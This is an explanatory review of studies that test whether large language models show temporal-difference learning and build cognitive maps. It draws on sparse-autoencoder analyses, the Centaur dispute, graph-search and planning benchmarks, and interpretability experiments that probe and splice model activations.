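In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) examined Llama 3 70B's choices and searched its internal activity for temporal-difference errors. A temporal-difference error is the gap between the value an agent expected and the value it now estimates, which is the quantity in square brackets in the Q-learning rule. It is large when a reward is surprising or a move leads somewhere unexpectedly good.

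They used sparse autoencoders to find such signals. These small networks learn to rewrite a model's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. The experimenters then looked for features whose activity rose and fell with the errors of a simulated learner.

Their first test was a simplified two-step task in which Llama chose left or right to enter one of two states, then chose left or right again for a reward. It played 100 games of 30 rounds, and the experimenters made random choices for it in the first seven rounds of each game. The 70-billion-parameter model often found the best route, while an 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

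Q-learning described Llama's choices better than a learner that used only immediate rewards, and much better than a rule that repeated frequent actions. But this version of the task had no rare transitions, so model-free and model-based learners would both keep taking the best route once they had found it. Demircan and colleagues also didn't include a model-based learner in their main comparison, so Q-learning's good fit doesn't show that Llama was model-free.

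One feature inside Llama, about two-fifths of the way through the network, had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error. In other versions of the task, it jumped when the rewards or transitions suddenly changed. When the experimenters set this feature to zero, Llama earned less and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing the feature with the lowest correlation didn't make Llama's choices less like Q-learning, but this control is weaker than it seems because a feature with almost no correlation may hardly ever be active.

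In a second task, Llama predicted the next moves of Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid from their earlier ones. Its predictions were better when the prompt included the true rewards rather than random ones. Removing four features that tracked the agents' errors made its predictions significantly worse, while removing four unrelated features changed them very little.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a graph with three clusters of five nodes and predicted each next node. After about 100 steps, it was right about 24% of the time, which was close to the best possible because each step went to one of roughly four neighbours at random.

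Demircan and colleagues compared two kinds of memory. Llama's features matched a successor representation (a maximum correlation of 0.62) better than a table of single steps (0.49). They also matched the errors that an agent makes while learning a successor representation (0.60) much better than the surprise of an agent that counts single steps (0.18). This second gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because once an agent has learned this graph, every move to a neighbour is about equally surprising. Its surprise therefore barely varies, which leaves little for Llama's features to correlate with.

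When the experimenters removed the feature that best matched the successor errors, Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, and the clusters became distorted in the next layer's activity. Llama therefore seems to use a signal of this kind. But a network can also calculate a successor table from a list of single steps, and Llama had the whole walk in its prompt, so it could have formed a representation that looks like a successor table without building it up one error at a time.

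Demircan and colleagues conclude that language models implement temporal-difference learning. Their interventions are good evidence that Llama computes something similar and uses it, but weaker evidence about what kind of learner Llama is, because it contained signals that resembled model-free values in one task and a successor representation in another.

### Reading a structure and learning it by reward

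The model-free learner failed in the six rooms because it still used the values it had learned for the lobby doors before the change. A language model given CogEval's version of the six rooms has never earned money behind either door. Its prompt contains the old layout, the change and the question, so it can work out both values from scratch when it answers.

A simple program could pass both revaluation tests by finding the largest sum of money in the text, looking up which room leads there, and working backwards to the lobby, always using the latest statement about each room. It would get the right answer after any change without learning anything from reward. The program would be planning with a model of the building, but the experimenter wrote that model.

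Failing a revaluation test is no more informative than passing it, because the language model may have misread the change, lost track of the rooms, or repeated its first answer, which is still in the conversation. A better score on reward revaluation than on transition revaluation suggested a successor table in people, but it would not in a language model, because replacing one number in a text is easier than joining the halves of two journeys.

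An experiment can also tell people the rewards and still be useful. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a version of the two-step task by Gläscher and colleagues, who first taught people the transitions thoroughly and then told them what each final outcome was worth. According to the review, only model-based control could produce good choices at the start, since no one had yet earned anything. A successor table formed during the training might also have been enough. But in either case people had to remember the transitions, whereas a language model can look them up in its prompt. People's reliance on model-based control also declined quickly as they experienced the rewards, which a single question can't reveal.

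A language model could still carry an outdated value within one prompt. Most language models process text from left to right and do not revise what they computed at earlier words when later words arrive. A model might mark room 2 as the better choice while reading the first description, then reuse that mark after the change. An experimenter would have to look at the model's internal activity to check for this, because a wrong answer could have many other causes.

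Classifying a model as one of the three learners makes more sense when it has to learn from outcomes. In a two-step task with meaningless names, the model isn't told which ship usually goes where, so it has to learn this from its trips. Its choices after rare trips would then show how it uses feedback. They wouldn't show what it had stored, because the record of every trip stays in the prompt. A model could reread the whole record each day and still choose like a model-free learner.

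The sorting works best when the model has learned the structure in training and can't read it in the prompt. An experimenter could train a model by reward, without any description of the building, until it reliably chose room 2 from the lobby. The experimenter would then make a change and train the model further only on what happens from rooms 3 and 4. The model's choices from the lobby after each kind of change would show which of the three learners it resembled.

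Van Seijen and colleagues used the same logic when they confined MuZero to the area around a changed goal. With a language model, the experimenter would also have to check that the further training hadn't erased what the model had learned about the lobby. Many models might fail because, as Lampinen and colleagues found, they can't combine facts stored in their weights even when they can easily combine the same facts in a prompt.

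### The dispute over Centaur

In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, including the two-step task. They proposed Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that Centaur's success doesn't justify this. The two-step task is central to the dispute because Centaur's developers used it in three ways. They showed that Centaur could predict people's choices when magic carpets replaced the spaceships. They reported that Centaur's own choices ranged from model-free to model-based in about the same proportions as people's. They found that Centaur's internal activity was better than the original Llama's at predicting brain scans of people doing the task.

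Da Pelo and colleagues object that Centaur was trained to match human choices, so a close match is unsurprising. Very different mechanisms can also produce the same choices. To illustrate this, they gave five newer models retrieved information about the task's rewards, without training them on human choices, and measured how well the models' answers matched people's.

The table compares the results with those published for Centaur. The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. The last column converts the error back to a typical probability.

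| Model | Error per choice | Typical probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 | 58% |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 | 56% |
| Mixture of model-free and model-based learning | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

The newer models came close to Centaur, but their good scores seem to have depended on information that participants didn't have when they chose. When Da Pelo and colleagues withheld information about the current trial's reward, the error rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, which is barely better than guessing. The experimenters also estimated the newer models' probabilities from repeated answers, whereas Centaur's came directly from the model. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model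 can predict people as well as Centaur does.

Their point about mechanisms doesn't depend on this experiment. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) support it better in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, though they weren't testing Centaur. They had a language model write and improve short programs that predict human choices, using two-step data from 548 people. The best programs fitted the data much better than the standard mixture of model-free and model-based learning. Searches that started from a purely model-free program ended with as good a fit as those that started from the mixture, although the programs may have gained some form of planning during the search.

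Many other programs can also beat the standard mixture, so Centaur's advantage over it can't show that Centaur has the human mechanism. Kwon and colleagues also warn that a program can fit choices well by using outcomes that came after those choices. They rejected such programs automatically by altering later data and checking whether earlier predictions changed. The same check would have been useful for the models that retrieved information about rewards.

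Da Pelo and colleagues score how closely Centaur's design follows theories of human learning. It gets 0.17 out of 1 for structure, compared with 0.96 for matching human performance. The low structure score partly reflects their assumptions. They give Centaur no credit for learning from feedback because its weights don't change during the task. But Demircan and colleagues found signals resembling prediction errors in a closely related Llama model whose weights didn't change either. Da Pelo and colleagues also give Centaur no credit for model-based evaluation because it has no explicit table of transitions, though it could have learned something equivalent.

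The brain scans don't settle the question, because two systems can have similar patterns of activity when they respond to the same sequence of choices and rewards. Da Pelo and colleagues report that ordinary language models could write plausible activity levels for 14 brain regions after seeing an example. This shows that a high correlation is easy to get, but it is a different test from predicting brain activity from Centaur's internal activity.

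Experimenters could learn more by changing Centaur's internal activity, as Demircan and colleagues did with Llama. They might first look for a signal that tracks whether a trip was common or rare. If Centaur chooses by combining transitions with rewards, removing that signal should make it more likely to repeat a choice after a rewarded rare trip but should barely change its choices between aliens.

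## Finding the right route without a map

When a language model passes a shortcut or detour test, it is tempting to argue like this:

1. The model gave a correct route that no one had shown it.
2. Only a map makes that possible.
3. The model therefore has a map.

A model can find the right route without a map. The route may be spelled out in its prompt, or the model may search a list of links between places without representing the whole maze. On an easy question, these methods give the same answer as a map, so experimenters have to change the question in ways that affect each method differently.

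### Four methods on one graph

Suppose a building has a hall, H, with two corridors. One leads through rooms D and R to room T, and the other leads through M and F to W. A prompt lists the six links in random order:

F–W, H–D, R–T, H–M, D–R, M–F

The model must then name the first room on the way from H to T. The answer is D, and a model could get this answer in four ways.

The model can't copy the route from the prompt because the list is shuffled. If the prompt had described a walk from H through D and R to T, the model could have found T in the text and repeated the walk.

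In a **written search**, the model works through the links in its reasoning tokens. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), which introduced graphs of this shape as a test, describes two ways to do this. The model can try each corridor from H until one ends at T, or it can start at T and walk back through R and D. Walking back is easier because the model never meets a fork.

**Internal search.** The model takes the same steps without writing them down. It has to finish them while computing the first word of its answer, within the transformer's fixed number of layers.

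**Reading off positions.** Before it sees the question, the model has already given each room a position, with rooms in the same corridor close together. Suppose T is at (0.9, 0.1), D at (0.8, 0.2) and M at (0.1, 0.9). The model can compare T with the two rooms next to the hall by multiplying their coordinates and adding the results:

T · D = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

T · M = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

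D matches better, so the model answers D without evaluating R. This is the only one of the four methods that requires the model to represent, before it gets a question, how rooms without a direct link are related.

### What each method predicts

| Change to the question | Copying | Written search | Internal search | Reading off positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The path gets longer | Little effect | Gradual decline | Failure beyond a certain length | Little effect |
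| The links are in a different order | Failure if this breaks up the route | More work, more mistakes | Failure on shorter paths | No effect once the positions exist |
| No written reasoning | Little effect | Failure | No effect | No effect |
| The goal comes after the description | Little effect | Little effect | Harder | No effect |
| The question is about distance or direction | Only what the prompt states | Adds up the links | Adds up a few links | Any two places, if the positions include this |

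The timing of the goal matters because most language models can't revise what they computed at earlier words. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that when multiple-choice options came before the passage, models scored almost the same as they did with no passage. In the building, if the prompt gives the goal T before the links, the model can pick out the useful links as it reads. If the goal comes last, the model has to search afterwards or prepare for every possible goal.

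Shuffling the prompt could also hurt a model that works out positions as it reads. If F–W comes first, the model can't yet place F or W in relation to the hall. Poor performance on a shuffled prompt is therefore only weak evidence that a model doesn't use positions.

To see how distance and direction could help, suppose each link is 10 metres long. D is north of H, R is east of D, and T is north of R. In the other corridor, M is east of H, F is east of M, and W is north of F. W is then 14 metres south-east of T in a straight line, but 60 metres away on foot. A searcher has to add up six links to work out the straight-line distance and direction, and may make a mistake at each one. A model with a layout only has to subtract one position from another, so this should be no harder for it than a question about two neighbouring rooms. The maze with invisible portals tested people in a similar way.

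### Shuffled links and late goals

In *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the same graphs with the links listed in different orders. Averaged over five prompt styles, the model found the shortest path 30% of the time when the order was random and 51% of the time when the list started at one node and worked outwards. When the model wrote out its reasoning and the links were listed in the order of the correct route, accuracy reached 79%, though that task is close to copying.

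Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, suggest that order matters because shuffling scatters the links from each node, which a sorted list keeps together. The model then has to scan the whole list for a node's neighbours at every step. The researchers tested six models on 49 kinds of graph problem, and shuffling hurt performance less when the format still kept each node's neighbours together, as one would expect if the models search the text.

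Larger models coped better with changes of format. Small models fine-tuned on graph problems were affected most, and some of their success came from patterns in the node numbers rather than from the graph. In one task, the correct answer always separated low-numbered nodes from high-numbered ones, and these models did worse when the experimenters renumbered the nodes. CogEval's numbered rooms could allow similar guesses, so success on a single numbering is weak evidence that a model even searched for a route.

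Changing the model can remove the effect of order completely. In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, Vajda (2026) built the graph's links into the attention mechanism of a small Llama model. In a test that required following several links, the model's accuracy stayed the same as the input grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, while the accuracy of an identically trained model that read the graph as text collapsed. But Vajda's model doesn't have to form a map from a description, because it receives the graph in another form.

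*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) varied the order of the links and when the goal appeared. Each graph was a star, with several arms of equal length leading out from one starting node, like the corridors from the hall. Frydenlund trained small transformers on the task from scratch, using two million examples. The table shows the percentage of 11 training runs that succeeded.

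| Order of links | Goal | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shuffled | After the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shuffled | Before the graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each arm in order | After the graph | 100 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Each arm in order | Before the graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With five arms in order, moving the goal to the end reduced success from 100% of runs to 9%, a larger effect than copying or positions would predict. But when the links were shuffled, neither naming the goal first nor using a design that could read the graph in both directions helped at all, so the main difficulty was joining the links. These results are about what a small network can learn from examples, and a large model that already knows how to search may behave differently.

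### Longer paths without written reasoning

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested much larger models on star graphs and asked only for the first node on the way to the goal. All the arms had the same length, so nothing near the start revealed the answer. They turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning, so it had to answer at once.

GPT-5.4 beat chance on arms of up to five links, or seven when the prompt included solved examples. This measure is generous, because a model only had to do detectably better than guessing with one of the numbers of arms tested. Arm length was a bigger obstacle than graph size. Models that easily solved larger graphs with shorter arms failed on a graph of only 13 nodes with arms of six links.

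Xu and colleagues trained several models on shorter arms and tested them on longer ones. The models often named a node on the correct arm that was too close to the goal, which in the building would mean answering R instead of D. This mistake made up 95% of one model's errors. These errors look like the result of searching backward from T and running out of layers before finishing.

When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the walk back from the goal, the models solved arms of twenty links after only 20 training updates. The limit for models that don't write out the walk may exist partly because the method is hard to discover. Models trained only on arms of six links never beat chance on those arms, but models trained on shorter arms could sometimes handle eight links. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and later models may go further.

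*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) provides a purer example of internal search. It tested whether a model that repeatedly passes its activity through the same layers could tell if a path connected two nodes. The model needed one pass for each link, and with one pass fewer it did no better than chance. Its designers built in this limit by letting each node exchange information only with its neighbours.

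As expected, performance declines more gradually when models write out their search. Kim and colleagues found that models trained to write out the whole search still solved more than 40% of grids with a complexity score of 25, although no training grid had scored above 15.

Models also sometimes stop searching and make up the rest of the route. In *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025), accuracy fell as the shortest path through a set of facts grew longer. Most of the wrong paths were shorter than the shortest real one, so they must have included a link that doesn't exist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet often reported that there was no path.

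### Positions learned before the question

The best evidence that a model can read off a route comes from graphs stored in its weights. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a single star graph with up to 50,000 nodes. The models learned each link separately, in both directions to avoid the reversal curse. They also learned the first step towards the ends of 75% of the arms. The experimenters then named the end of one remaining arm and asked for the first step towards it.

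Some models got every answer right on graphs with arms of up to ten links without writing out any reasoning. But models of this type fail on tiny star graphs when the links are in the prompt.

To explain this, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare two ways of storing links. In the first, each node has an arbitrary code and a separate table records which pairs are linked. Finding the first step then means looking up one link after another, which is very hard to learn from final answers alone. In the second, the codes themselves reflect how the nodes are connected, as the positions of T, D and M did. The model then needs only one comparison to find the first step.

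The trained models used the second kind of storage. The code for the end of an arm was closer to the code for that arm's first node than to the codes for the first nodes of other arms. This was true even of models that had learned only the separate links, and these models could then learn to find first steps on arms they had never practised. When the experimenters kept the codes fixed during training, the models couldn't learn the task.

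This resembles a cognitive map formed by latent learning, because the models had stored how distant nodes were related before that information was useful. The result is surprising because a table of pairs would have been enough to memorise the links. On small graphs, the table needed only two steps of training, while the arrangement by position took about 100.

But these positions mainly show which nodes belong together. A model could learn from them that T is on the same arm as D without learning that R is between them, and the links had no lengths or directions to learn. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also report success on some harder graphs. Their comparison with prompts is uneven too, since one model was trained on a single graph while the other had to handle a new graph each time.

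### Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi

Many tests of planning don't involve learning a place. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a target pattern, moving one block at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 3 disks take 7 moves and 10 disks take 1,023.

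In these tests, the model gets all the rules at the start, and they don't change. Only the number of blocks or disks varies. The score usually depends on whether every move is legal and the plan reaches the goal. The model never explores without a purpose, and no route closes after the model has learned the way. At each step it needs only the rules, the goal and the current arrangement. Ten disks can be arranged in 59,049 ways, but a solver doesn't have to represent them all.

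A long plan isn't necessarily hard to find. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, stopped solving the Tower of Hanoi at eight or nine disks, depending on its settings. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that each move follows from a simple rule. It reports that several models, when asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, wrote correct ones in fewer than 5,000 tokens.

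Small mistakes may explain much of the collapse. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would finish the 8-disk puzzle about 77% of the time and the 10-disk puzzle about 36% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave the disks random labels, so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and found that accuracy fell as expected if small errors were accumulating. *The Illusion of Thinking* points out that R1 also collapsed when it chose tokens without randomness. This rules out unlucky token choices, but not errors in the model's internal calculations. R1's failure on a river-crossing puzzle is stronger evidence against the small-mistakes explanation, because that puzzle needs only 11 moves, too few for small errors to add up.

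Blocksworld has a similar weakness as a test of search. A model can always solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the target from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. A test that accepts any valid plan therefore measures how reliably a model follows a procedure more than how well it searches.

Newer models do very well on these tests. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have solved Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and the longest valid plans in the tests had 1,194 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) compared models with conventional planning programs on 360 new problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional program 234, and GPT-3.5 none. Replacing meaningful names with arbitrary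 ones lowered scores, so familiar words had helped the models somewhat, but Gemini remained competitive.

In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 difficult Blocksworld problems. Fast Downward, a well-known planning program, solved 13 within a five-minute limit. The experimenters chose problems that are hard for planning programs, so this isn't a fair ranking, but the old finding that language models can't plan is out of date.

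None of this shows that the models have maps, because Fast Downward also produces plans it was never given, using a list of rules and a search procedure.

### Rats that seem to search

A subject that searches may still have a map. In the 1948 article, Tolman described how rats often stop at a junction and look back and forth before choosing. The psychologist Karl Muenzinger had called this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seems to try each path in its head instead of walking it.

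In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish reported recordings of many place cells at once in the hippocampus during such a pause. They used the activity to work out which location the cells represented from moment to moment. While the rat stood at the junction, the represented location moved ahead of it, first down one path and then down the other.

This looks like a search through a stored map of the maze. It doesn't prove that the rat was comparing outcomes, because the cells could become active in this order without affecting its choice. Looking back and forth may also help a rat gather information by sight or smell. But if the usual interpretation is right, even an animal with a map has to search it to find a route.

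### Whether a graph and a search make a map

A stored graph with a search procedure handles new goals, closed doors and new connections, and it passes the transition test that a successor representation fails. People can cite these abilities to argue that it is already a cognitive map. Qin and colleagues found that language models mostly store separate links and join them when a question requires it, and they still call the result a cognitive map.

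Warren, as well as Peer and colleagues, would disagree, since they reserve the term for a layout. This part of the dispute is mostly about a word, because both sides agree about which tasks each representation can support. Researchers can report which representation their experiment tested for.

A more serious objection is that the graph may be only in the prompt, not in the model. A traveller with a printed list of train connections may reach the right station without remembering the network, so using such a list can't be enough to show an internal representation.

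The written search that Kim and colleagues call a cognitive map is also tied to one goal. Their models write the search only after they are given the goal, and stop when they reach it. A search for T that started at T and worked back to the hall would never mention W, so it would not help if the goal changed to W.

Qin and colleagues point out that reasoning tokens make the distinction less clear, because a model may build and revise a map while it searches. For example, it might first rewrite the shuffled links as two complete corridors, then use them to answer questions about any room. That would be closer to a map than a search for T alone would be.

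An experimenter could test this by deleting the original list, keeping the model's notes and naming a new goal. A correct answer would show that the notes described more than the first route. But this test can't show what the model represented internally while reading the list, because deleting the list also removes the activity the model computed from it. To find that out, the experimenter would have to keep the list and examine or change that activity directly.

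## Evidence from inside the models

Each layer of a transformer computes a long list of numbers for every token the model reads. These lists are the model's internal states. If the model has a cognitive map, it should be somewhere in these states, and researchers can look for it by reading or changing them.

### Reading a state and changing it

Probing is a way to read a model's internal states. The experimenter records the model's activity on many mazes, then trains a small separate program, the probe, to use that activity to predict something about each maze, such as where a room is. If the probe also succeeds on mazes it wasn't trained on, the activity contains that information.

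Even if a probe finds a map in a model's states, the model may not use it. In the building with two corridors leading from a hall, one to room T and the other to room W, a probe might correctly read from the states that T is in the same corridor as D, while the model finds its answer by searching the list of links. If the states contain only the links, a large enough probe could also learn to join them itself, and would then seem to have found a map.

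A causal intervention changes the model's internal states and then tests its answer. For example, an experimenter might alter the activity at T so that it represents T as being in the other corridor. If the model now names M as the first room on the way to T, it must be using what the experimenter changed. If it still names D, the result is less clear, because the information may also be stored elsewhere in the model. A large change can also produce activity that no ordinary text would cause, so experimenters usually compare it with a random change of the same size.

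### Splicing two prompts together

Qin and colleagues relied mainly on interventions. They tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families. Their 14 settings included family trees, comparisons of age and height, company hierarchies, genes that activate or repress each other, and variables that are equal or unequal. Each prompt stated two relationships among three people or things. The model then answered a question in one word, without written reasoning.

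In a "mosaic experiment", the experimenters recorded a model's activity as it read a control prompt and a donor prompt. They replaced part of the control's activity with the matching part of the donor's, held the result fixed and asked the model a question. The answer showed which relationships the model could recover from the spliced states. They ran each experiment 50 times with new names.

In the first experiment, the control was "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The donor was "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." The experimenters replaced the states at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". Four accounts of how a model stores a relationship predict different answers:

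| How the model stores the relationships | Eve's mother | Eve's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| A tag on the second name, such as "has mother Daisy" | Daisy | None |
| The words in order | Alice | None |
| Two separate mother–daughter pairs, linked by a shared name | Alice | None |
| One structure with three slots, and a name attached to each | Alice | Carol |

The models answered "Alice" and "Carol", and they also treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family. When asked to name Alice's daughter, Gemma 3 27B split its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names were now attached to the middle slot. The pattern was similar in every setting and every model that could do the task.

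Qin and colleagues next asked how a name is attached to a slot. The simplest possibility is addition:

activity for a name in a slot ≈ pattern for the name + pattern for the slot

If so, subtracting the activity for Daisy in the first slot from the activity for Daisy in the last slot should cancel out Daisy and leave only the difference between the slots. The experimenters added this difference to the activity for Alice in another prompt and subtracted it from the activity for Carol. In most settings, the models then behaved as if Alice and Carol had changed places. This result helps explain why the models handled invented names, since the pattern for a slot doesn't depend on who fills it.

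### Links or positions

Three slots could still hold either a graph or something closer to a layout. A model might store the link from Alice to Beth and the link from Beth to Carol, and join them only when a question requires it. Or it might compute each person's position as it processes the text, as in path integration, so that its internal states for Carol would already reflect her relationship to Alice.

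To separate these accounts, Qin and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in the first relationship. In the control prompt, Alice has daughter Beth, and Beth has daughter Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In the donor prompt, Alice has *mother* Beth, and Beth has daughter Carol, so Carol is Alice's sister. They moved the states for "has daughter Carol" from the donor into the control.

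If those states hold only the link from Beth to Carol, nothing relevant has changed, so Carol should still be Alice's granddaughter. If they hold Carol's position in the family, she should become Alice's sister. The models generally treated her as the granddaughter, with similar results across models and settings. Qin and colleagues conclude that models mostly store relationships as pairwise links and join them when asked a question.

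The exceptions were clearest in family trees. When the experimenters exchanged the roles of the two prompts, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions according to the donor's family and others according to the control's, from the same spliced states. Llama 3.1 70B also followed the donor in one case. A spare copy of the donor's first link in the transferred states could explain these answers, but it doesn't easily explain why the splice also disrupted a question about Beth and Carol, whose relationship was the same in both prompts. Information about positions would explain the disruption, because Carol's position from one family no longer fits Beth's from the other. Some models may therefore hold information about both links and positions. Qin and colleagues don't know what determines which kind a model uses.

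The main experiment also has a gap. The splice ended at Carol's name, so the full stop after it still had its activity from the control prompt. A model that summed up the whole family at the full stop would also have answered "granddaughter". Replacing the full stop's activity too would rule this out.

In their last experiments, Qin and colleagues studied how a model retrieves what it has stored. The model stores pairs of keys and values for each token, and later tokens retrieve a value by matching its key. They found that some pairs let the model find the slot for a given name, while others let it find the name for a given slot. In Gemma 3 27B, they could erase information about names from all but about 200 keys and values, roughly 1% of the total, without performance falling much.

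The researchers planted a false memory by editing some of the remaining pairs. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now named Daisy as Beth's mother. No family tree allows both answers, so the model was evidently not checking them against a single consistent tree. However, the erased pairs could sometimes support retrieval of an answer too.

This evidence is strong, but it covers only a very small problem. Three of the settings were spatial, and each placed its locations along a single line, such as a library east of a museum that is east of a station. None of the settings had loops, dead ends or a choice between routes. With only two links, storing positions in advance would save the model almost no computation.

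### A layout learned from random walks

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on a maze-like task and found something closer to a layout inside them. The networks used the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 124 million weights. Each environment was a 4 × 4 grid of places with random two-letter names, and text such as "aq EAST px SOUTH" described a walk through it. The names changed with every grid, so a model had to work out each grid from its prompt.

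The foraging model learned to predict each next step in 120-step random walks. A second model was given a walk that visited all 16 places once and had to output the shortest path between two of those places. A third was a copy of the second, trained further to find shortest paths after random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

Probes predicted the coordinates of a place from the foraging model's states with an R² of about 0.93 by layer 8, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average position. The two main directions of variation in the activity also lined up with the grid's two axes.

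The experimenters set the states of all the earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer, then had the model complete a loop. After going east, south and west, for example, a step north leads back to the start, though the walk has never used that last link. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, the model's accuracy was near zero when they zeroed the states at an early layer, but 100% when they did so at layer 8 or later, because by then the model had already extracted the information it needed from the direction words.

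The shortest-path models never reached such a point. Their accuracy recovered only gradually as the experimenters removed the directions in later layers, and they depended on the moves in all 12 layers. The second model also gave nearly identical states to places that mirrored each other across the middle of the grid.

These differences matched how well the models performed on larger grids. On 5 × 5 grids, the foraging model still predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time. The second model was perfect on its own task, but on a 5 × 5 grid it found only 3.6% of the shortest paths between opposite edges. The third found 78% of those paths, but averaged 42.2% on 5 × 5 grids overall and 17.4% on 6 × 6 grids.

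The foraging model didn't always use a layout. After only two or three steps, it was always right, but it strongly favoured undoing its last move, which is legal in any grid. Its accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then rose above 96% after 30. It seems to have stopped using this simple rule before it had seen enough of the grid to use a layout instead.

This looks like the advantage of exploring without a goal, which also appeared in the taxi models, but the models here also differed in what they learned to predict. The foraging model was trained to predict every step of the walk, whereas the shortest-path models learned only from the routes they wrote, which averaged about four places. The layout may come from predicting each step, with or without a goal. A useful control would be a shortest-path model that also had to predict the walk it was reading.

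Baumgartner and colleagues found a layout inside the foraging model but didn't test whether the model could use it to plan a route to a named goal. They also removed the moves without altering the coordinates the probe found. A more direct test of whether the model uses those coordinates would be to shift a place's coordinates by one square and check whether the predicted neighbours shift too.

### Graphs that appear as a model reads

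Models trained on ordinary text can also form a structure while reading a walk. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a grid or a ring. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a long walk through the words, or a series of neighbouring pairs, without describing the arrangement or giving any directions.

They averaged the model's recent activity for each word and plotted the averages along the two main directions of variation. After enough text, the words formed a recognisable grid or ring in the deeper layers. To measure this, they used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

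E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activity for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when linked words have similar activity. It fell as the model processed more text and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

Park and colleagues prove that if the activity minimises this energy without being identical for every word, its two main directions give the same drawing as a standard method that uses only the links. A graph with no lengths or compass directions can therefore look like a floor plan, so in the terms of the earlier debate, the picture of a grid is evidence of a graph and not of a layout.

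Copying is another possible explanation, because a model can name a valid neighbour by finding an earlier mention of the current word and repeating what came next. Park and colleagues compared Llama with two versions of an ideal copier, one that needs to have seen a word once and one that needs to have seen it twice. On a ring of 50 words, the first version should have seen about 64% of them after 50 random draws (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, which didn't fit either version, though a less reliable copier might still fit. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) makes a sharper prediction, that a model that only counts transitions should not need disproportionately more text to settle on a densely linked grid rather than a ring, whereas a model that infers whole graphs might.

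Park and colleagues also tried a simple intervention. They took the activity for the current word and changed only its position in the plot to match that of another word. This table shows how often the model's first choice was then a neighbour of that other word:

| Change to the activity | Ring | Grid |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random | 17% | 16% |
| Two main directions | 61% | 57% |
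| Three main directions | 77% | 68% |

The structure therefore affects what the model does next, although Park and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. When they linked the days of the week in an unusual order, the ordinary weekly cycle still took up the two main directions. The new order appeared in the third and fourth, but the model followed it when given enough text.

A cognitive map should also help with tasks that the model wasn't already doing. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. All four formed the same kind of structure and could continue a walk when it appeared at the start of their own reply. But they did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in a separate reply, even though the structure in their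 states was just as clear.

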